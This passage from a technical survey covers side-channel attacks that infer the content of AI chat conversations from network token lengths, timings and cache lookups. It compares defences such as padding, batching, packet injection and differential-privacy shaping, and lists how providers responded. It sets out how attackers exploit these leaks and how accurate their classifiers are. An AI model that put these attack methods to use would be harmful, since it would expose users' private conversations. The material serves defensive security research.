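For three of the four models tested, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to arrive with protection as without it when the prompt was 2,000 words, but arrived 2% to 4% sooner when the prompt was 100,000 words. The unprotected system apparently didn't overlap tokenizing with prefill, so this speed-up doesn't show that hiding the lookups adds no delay. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processed prompts faster than the tokenizer could reshuffle, so its first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even with long prompts. Protecting the detokenizer added less than 1% to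 the time between tokens. The tokenizer's copies took up an extra 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory.

The prompt's length remains visible. Lee and colleagues calculated how much this would help an attacker who knew that a prompt came from a list of 20,000. On average, knowing the length narrowed the list to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts, or about two for prompts over 500 bytes. OTRO also protects only the conversion between text and token numbers, so it wouldn't stop SparSEEty.

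### Local signals and network token lengths

The next table compares these signals with the token lengths that some services reveal over the network.

| Signal | What it reveals | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Network token lengths | The length of each reply token | Anyone on the network path |
| Detokenizer timings | Which of 64 groups each reply token probably belongs to | A program on the same processor core that can send the model prompts |
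| Embedding lookups | Exact tokens, with some missing or false | A program that shares the model file in memory |
| Tokenizer lookups in encrypted memory | Pieces of the prompt's text | The cloud host |
| Skipped neurons | A pattern that usually identifies the token, in prompts and replies | A cloud host with the model's weights |

Detokenizer timings sort the vocabulary into 64 groups, far more than the number of common token lengths. But about a quarter of the timings fall into the wrong group, while unpadded lengths can be exact. If the errors were independent, an attacker would get all ten groups right for a ten-token phrase only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). So the attacker can't reject a guessed phrase because of a single mismatch, as a network observer with exact lengths can.

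A network observer can record many people without touching their computers, whereas a local attacker has to get a program onto each machine. A program running under the victim's own account might be able to open saved conversations directly, without a cache attack. Local attacks are therefore a greater concern on shared servers, where the operating system keeps users' files apart, and on confidential cloud machines, where customers rely on encryption to keep the host from reading their data.

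## Defences, their costs and who uses them

A network observer relies on the size, timing and number of a service's messages. The service can disguise any of these, but this adds delay or data. The table compares six ways of doing so.

| Defence | What it hides | What still shows | Added delay | Added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact length of each token | Number and timing of messages, approximate total length | Almost none | Small |
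| Fixed-size padding | Differences in length between messages | Number and timing of messages | Almost none | Small to very large, depending on the size chosen |
| Batching | Individual token lengths and the gaps between tokens | Length and timing of each batch, total length | The time it takes to fill a batch | None, and often a saving |
| Packet injection | Which messages are real | A blurred version of the sizes and timings | None | Two to three times the traffic |
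| Constant-rate sending | Sizes, gaps and bursts | When sending starts and stops | Up to one interval, or more if text has to queue | Large |
| No streaming | Everything about individual tokens | Total size and total time | The time it takes to write the whole reply | None |

These defences work only against network observers. Defending against a co-tenant's attack requires separate caches or a system like Yan and Zhang's Mirage, and defending against an attack on the tokenizer's memory requires one like Lee and colleagues' OTRO.

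### Random and fixed-size padding

Cloudflare adds a field called "p" to every message and fills it with a random number of characters, which the user's program ignores. The table shows part of the company's example, without the formatting that every message shares.

| Token | Length | Padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "portugal" | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| " is" | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| " a" | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| " southern" | 9 | 2 | 11 |

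The message with " a" is now larger than the one with " southern", so an observer can't work out either length. But random amounts tend to average out over a long reply. Suppose that a reply has 200 tokens with an average length of 4.5 characters, or 900 characters in total, and that the service pads each token with 0 to 15 bytes, all equally likely. The average padding is 7.5 bytes, with a standard deviation of 4.6. For the whole reply, the padding averages 1,500 bytes, with a standard deviation of:

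4.6 × √200 ≈ 65 bytes

An observer who knows the padding rule can estimate the true length by subtracting 1,500 bytes from the total. About two-thirds of the time, the estimate is within 65 bytes, or about 7%, of the true length. With 25 tokens, the typical error would be about 20%. The observer can also add up the sizes within each part of the reply and see roughly where the tokens get longer or shorter.

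Padding of 0 to 63 bytes would raise the typical error for the 200-token reply to about 29%, but it would add 6,300 bytes on average. That is still small compared with the reply's formatting. Bouazizi measured about 400 bytes of traffic per token, so this padding would increase traffic by about 8%, and the smaller padding by about 2%.

Predictable padding can lose much of its protective effect if a server compresses the stream before encrypting it. In Cloudflare's example, the padding always runs through the alphabet from "a", and compression would shrink this repeated sequence to almost nothing. Random characters are much harder to compress.

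Fixed-size padding makes every message the same size, so message sizes reveal nothing about the text. But if each message carries one token, an observer can still count the messages to get the exact number of tokens, and speculative decoding still produces visible bursts. Hiding the bursts too takes far more padding, because every group of tokens has to be padded to the size of the largest possible group.

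### Batching and packet injection

Batching leaves an observer with fewer and less detailed measurements. If a model writes a token every 0.02 seconds, the first token in a batch of five waits 0.08 seconds for the others, which a reader would hardly notice. In a batch of 20, it waits 0.38 seconds, and the text starts to appear in visible jumps. A service can also group tokens by decoding step, which blurs the bursts from speculative decoding.

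McDonald and Bar Or suspect that most providers that send tokens in batches do so to send fewer messages or update the screen less often, not to protect privacy.

Packet injection mixes dummy messages with the real ones. Each dummy carries an encrypted label, which lets the user's program recognise and discard it but which an observer can't read. The server still sends real tokens as soon as they are ready. McDonald and Bar Or prefer packet injection to constant-rate sending because they expect bandwidth to matter less to providers than speed.

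They tested padding, batching and injection with the same AUPRC measure as in their main experiment, where a random ranking would score about 46%.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini hosted by | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Only the padding result comes from traffic that a service had defended. The researchers simulated batching and injection by altering existing recordings. For batching, they added up the sizes and delays of every five messages. For injection, they inserted dummy messages at random intervals averaging half the usual gap between messages, with random sizes chosen to resemble real ones. They estimated that injection typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

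The results in the table are close to a worst case. McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect. Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. They don't know why GPT-4o mini benefited so little. Batching also doesn't guarantee protection, since the original attack worked almost perfectly on Alibaba's services, which already sent several tokens at a time.

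The benefits of injection also varied widely between models, as the next table shows. Each arrow points from the score without injection to the score with it.

| Model | Attack using sizes | Attack using timings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% → 93.8% | 79.6% → 75.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% → 88.6% | 64.4% → 64.6% |
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 90.0% → 72.1% | 70.4% → 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 87.8% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 60.9% |
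| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 81.0% → 81.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.5% → 79.4% | 81.1% → 77.2% |

Injection helped most with services that sent one token at a time and did almost nothing for Gemini, which already sent large batches.

*NetEcho* simulated a cruder form of injection by inserting copies of real packets at random positions. The next table shows how often a classifier could still tell which of ten subjects was correct. The headings give the number of dummy packets as a percentage of the number of real ones.

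| Traffic | 1% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, legal | 94.1% | 93.9% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek, medical | 98.6% | 98.0% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-based chatbot, legal | 90.6% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-based chatbot, medical | 90.5% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% |
| vLLM chatbot, legal | 87.0% | 77.1% | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| vLLM chatbot, medical | 68.8% | 30.0% | 23.9% | 31.9% |

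In most cases, a few dummy packets made little difference, while one dummy per real packet nearly defeated the classifier. But accuracy often changed abruptly, and for the last row it was higher with 5% dummies (94.0%) than with 1%. These jumps suggest that training sometimes failed, in which case a more careful attacker could do better. McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers still worked well on GPT-4o mini with even more dummy traffic.

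### Constant-rate sending and no streaming

A service that sends equally large packets at fixed intervals reveals nothing through their sizes or the gaps between them. Suppose it sends a packet that holds up to 40 characters every 0.1 seconds. The model in the padding example produces 225 characters a second, so the packets have enough room, and no text waits longer than 0.1 seconds. If the packets start as soon as the prompt arrives, they also hide the time to first token.

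An observer could still see when the reply ended and estimate its length. The model needs four seconds to write 900 characters, so packets that stopped after four seconds would suggest a reply of about that length. To prevent this, the service could keep sending packets for 30 seconds after every prompt. It would then send 300 packets with room for 12,000 characters, more than 13 times what this reply needs, and any reply that took longer than 30 seconds would still stand out.

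Turning off streaming is simpler. The service sends the complete reply as one message, which removes token lengths, bursts and the gaps between tokens. In this example, the user waits four seconds, plus prefill, before seeing anything. The total size and time still reveal the reply's length, which was enough for Zhang and colleagues to infer the language of translations in their experiments. Rounding every reply up to a multiple of 1,000 bytes would hide most of the information in the size and add fewer than 1,000 bytes per reply, but the time would still give a rough estimate of the length.

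### Differentially private shaping

A service can also choose a defence between small amounts of padding and a constant stream, adjusting its traffic to the amount of text and adding enough randomness to limit what an observer can learn. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) does this using differential privacy, a mathematical standard first developed for publishing statistics from databases without exposing individual records.

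NetShaper collects outgoing data in a queue. At fixed intervals, it measures the queue's length, adds random noise to the result, and sends that number of bytes. It makes up any shortfall with dummy bytes and leaves any excess data in the queue. The table shows an invented example.

| Interval | Bytes in the queue | Noise | Bytes sent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | +25 | 115 | 25 dummy bytes |
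| 2 | 100 | −30 | 70 | 30 bytes wait |
| 3 | 80, including the 30 that waited | +15 | 95 | 15 dummy bytes |

If M is the noisy measurement, differential privacy requires the following for any two similar streams d and d′ and any set R of possible results:

P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

The number ε limits how much an observer can learn, and δ is a small probability that this limit fails. If ε is 0.1, no result is more than about 11% more likely with one of two similar streams than with the other, apart from δ. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how NetShaper works. The operator must choose how similar two streams have to be for the guarantee to cover them, and covering streams that differ more requires more noise.

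The guarantee weakens as a stream gets longer. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so 40 intervals at 0.1 each total 4. Some results could then be about 55 times as likely with one stream as with the other (e⁴ ≈ 55). Sabzi and colleagues use a more precise calculation that gives a smaller total, but long replies are still less protected than short ones.

The NetShaper paper tests its defence on a video service and a web service. Without protection, its best classifier was more than 99% accurate at identifying which of 100 YouTube videos somebody was watching. The paper reports that a little noise defeated the best attacks, but that a strong mathematical guarantee would require large overheads. At settings with lower overheads, users therefore depend partly on attackers not finding a better classifier, as they do with ordinary padding.

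NetShaper also needs equipment or software at both ends of the connection. A company could install one end at the edge of its network, where many employees' traffic would share the extra bandwidth used by the dummy data. But the AI provider would have to run the other end. Sabzi and colleagues didn't test NetShaper on AI chats, where readers may notice delays that a video player would hide by loading ahead.

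### Does padding remove the practical risk?

McDonald and Bar Or believe that padding weakens the attack enough that it probably isn't a practical risk with current techniques, though better ones could change this. Microsoft came to the same view after checking the padding on its Azure service.

This is plausible for subjects that come up rarely. In the original tests, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's undefended GPT-4o mini, about the same as it later scored on the padded version. The researchers projected that if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, and the attack caught 20% of the conversations about money laundering, only 1.5% of the conversations it flagged would be about that subject.

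The 92.9% score on padded traffic doesn't by itself show that padding removes the practical risk. LightGBM, the classifier used in the padding test, had scored slightly lower, 91.3%, on the first set of undefended recordings. If 92.9% meant no practical risk, the undefended service would already have been safe in that first test. The fall from 97.5% to 92.9% is better evidence that padding helps, because the researchers recorded padded and unpadded traffic in parallel. But they report the padding result only for LightGBM, and DistilBERT had done better when it had more training data.

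*NetEcho* suggests that the value of padding depends on the service. Its classifier chose among ten medical or ten legal subjects, first using only the number of tokens in each group and then adding the average token length. The table shows its accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

| Set-up | Medical, group sizes only | Medical, with lengths | Legal, group sizes only | Legal, with lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
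| DeepSeek chatbot | 73.3% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 93.7% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-based chatbot | 11.2% | 92.0% | 10.5% | 89.2% |
| vLLM chatbot | 77.7% | 91.6% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| vLLM API | 76.5% | 87.4% | 60.9% | 85.6% |

According to *NetEcho*, padding reduces the classifier's accuracy to the level in the "group sizes only" columns. On GPT services, which send tokens in nearly uniform groups, an observer would do little better than guess. On DeepSeek's services, the observer would still recognise most of the medical subjects and more than half of the legal ones.

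These columns somewhat overstate the protection from random padding, because they are based on the assumption that it hides all information about length. An observer could still estimate the length of a reply, or of a long passage within it. But choosing among ten known subjects is much easier than finding one rare subject in everybody's traffic. Padding may therefore have been enough to prevent mass surveillance of GPT users with the attacks of 2025. It offers much less protection when the groups of tokens vary with the text and the observer has only a short list of possibilities.

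Pouryousef and colleagues argue that hiding only packet sizes or only timings leaves the most useful signal, the pattern of bursts. Their results for chats with a single model don't quite show this, because when they removed packet sizes from the data, they kept the number of bytes in each burst, which padding would also change. Their tests on teams of agents are more convincing. The classifier still identified the team's task more than half the time without any sizes or volumes, so padding alone wouldn't conceal what agents are doing.

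### Seven kinds of deployment

A user's protection depends on the whole route from the model to the screen. *NetEcho* surveyed dozens of applications in 2025 and sorted them into seven types.

| Type of service | Examples | Protection on the way to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot run by a company that hosts open models | DeepSeek, Silicon Flow | None |
| API for an open model | DeepSeek, Silicon Flow | One to three tokens per packet |
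| Chatbot run by the maker of a closed model | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Batching and padding |
| API for a closed model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | About two tokens per packet |
| Another company's chatbot using a closed model's API | Harvey, Glass Health | None, because the API's batching is lost |
| Chatbot using a model service that pads its replies | Applications built on Cloudflare | None, because the padding is lost |
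| API on a company's own servers | FastChat | Groups of varying size from speculative decoding |

Only the chatbots run by the makers of closed models had what *NetEcho* considers full protection. The paper names Harvey, a legal assistant, and Glass Health as examples of other companies' chatbots. The team ran its experiments on a GPT-based chatbot it built with common web software, so the results don't measure the security of either product.

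The entry for closed models' APIs also needs updating. *NetEcho*, published in October 2025, names Cloudflare as the only company known to pad its API traffic, but OpenAI had introduced padding that August. *NetEcho*'s data may predate that change. The paper also reconstructed some traces from the text of replies, so those traces wouldn't include padding.

### How an application loses the padding

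When somebody uses an application built on another company's model, the reply makes two separate encrypted journeys. The provider sends it to the application's server, which decrypts it and sends it on to the user over a new connection. Suppose that the provider puts " your" and " rash" into one packet and pads each token:

1. The application's server decrypts the packet and finds two messages, each with a token and some padding.
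2. Its software takes out the tokens and discards the padding, which has no use in the application.
3. It sends " your" and " rash" to the user in separate messages of its own.

An observer near the provider sees only the padded packet, but an observer on the user's Wi-Fi can measure both token lengths. *NetEcho* shows the effect of losing the batching. With token lengths included, its classifier identified 73.0% of medical subjects from the GPT-4o API and 92.0% from the GPT-based chatbot. For legal subjects, the figures were 80.7% and 89.2%.

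The same limitation affects Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which passes requests to other companies' models and pads all streamed replies. Cloudflare presents it as protection for customers whose model provider hasn't fixed the leak, and it does protect the connection from the gateway to the customer. If the customer is an application that streams the text to its own users, the application also has to protect that connection.

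*NetEcho* found that widely used frameworks such as Next.js had no built-in support for this, so developers would have to modify how their websites receive messages. Adding fields to an API can also break programs that expect the standard format. According to a comment in its code, the programming library async-openai leaves OpenAI's padding setting out of a request unless the developer has chosen a value, because some compatible services, such as NVIDIA NIM, reject fields they don't recognise.

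The padding built into TLS 1.3 requires no change to the website or the API format, because the receiver's encryption software removes it before the application sees the message. An application's operator could in principle turn it on at the server that handles encryption.

### How companies responded

Cloudflare was among the first to respond, adding padding to Workers AI, which runs models for customers, and to AI Gateway in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported the attack through its bug bounty programme. Its engineers could reproduce the researchers' examples, but accuracy "varied immensely" when they tried other prompts and models. They had seen no malicious use of the attack, and noted that an attacker can't check a reconstructed reply against the original. *NetEcho* later partly overcame this limit by sending its guess to the same application and comparing the traces.

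McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. They write that they contacted 28, although the 28 models in their results table came from only 11. Four companies introduced defences over the next few months:

- OpenAI, in August, added a field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length.
- xAI also addressed the problem in August, but neither the paper nor Microsoft's blog post describes how.
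- Mistral added a field called "p" in September, with a similar effect.
- Microsoft rated the risk as moderate and in October adopted OpenAI's method for the models it hosts on Azure.

Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied to repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or delayed publication until November 2025 to give companies time to respond, and they don't name those that declined or didn't reply.

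### Defences in late 2026

OpenAI still offers padding. In late November 2026, *Create a model response*, the reference for its main API, listed it as a streaming option called "include_obfuscation". According to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, OpenAI's documentation of the option for Java programmers, padding is on by default and adds a small amount of data. Developers who trust the network between their application and OpenAI can turn it off to save bandwidth.

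The Java documentation describes the field's purpose as "to normalize payload sizes", which could mean making all messages the same size. Microsoft describes the same field as random text of variable length. Equal sizes would hide the number of characters in a long reply, while random amounts would still allow an approximate count.

*Create a request*, the API reference from the Russian technology company Yandex, lists the same option. *ConverseStream*, the AWS reference for streaming on Amazon's Bedrock platform, lists no padding option or field. Amazon may still pad its replies, since a service can add fields it doesn't document.

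The table combines this documentation with earlier evidence about other providers.

| Provider | Defence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Padding by default, which developers can turn off | November 2026 for the option |
| Amazon Bedrock | No padding option or field documented | Current documentation |
| Yandex | Padding option documented | Current documentation |
| Microsoft Azure | Padding | November 2025 |
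| Mistral | Padding | November 2025 |
| xAI | A defence of an undisclosed kind | November 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots | Batching and padding | October 2025 |
| Anthropic and Google APIs | About two tokens per packet | October 2025 |
| DeepSeek | None for the chatbot, one to three tokens per packet for the API | October 2025 |
| Cloudflare | Padding | March 2024 |

The entries from 2025 and earlier may be out of date, because providers can change their traffic without announcing it. *NetEcho* reports two tokens per packet for Anthropic and Google, but that figure describes a whole type of service. McDonald and Bar Or estimated larger groups of tokens for the Claude and Gemini models they tested.

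### What users can do

Most of the work falls to providers and developers, but Microsoft suggests that users avoid highly sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust, choose providers that have introduced defences, turn off streaming where possible, and use a VPN.

Choosing a provider is easiest for people who use the provider's own chatbot. If they use another company's application, they can't infer from its model whether the application pads or batches its own messages. They also can't tell from the screen, because text may appear smoothly even if it arrives in large batches. Developers can turn off streaming when they call a model through an API, but many chatbots don't offer users that choice.

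Avoiding café Wi-Fi keeps traffic away from other people on that network, but the user's internet provider can still record it at home. A VPN adds another layer of encryption and sends the traffic through the VPN company's server. People on the local network and the internet provider see that server's address instead of the AI service's, which makes it harder for them to tell which traffic to analyse. Other activity through the VPN at the same time can also obscure the timing and length of the replies.

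An ordinary VPN doesn't hide packet sizes or timing. It adds its own data to each packet and forwards it almost immediately, so a long token still tends to produce a larger packet than a short one. Alhazbi and colleagues' method of recognising models still worked through a VPN, though less accurately.

The VPN company can see what the internet provider would otherwise see, including the user's address, the AI service's address, and the sizes and timing of the original encrypted packets. An observer between the VPN server and the AI service sees the same packets but not the user's address. A VPN is therefore most useful to someone who trusts the VPN company more than the local network, and it works best with a service that also pads and batches its replies.
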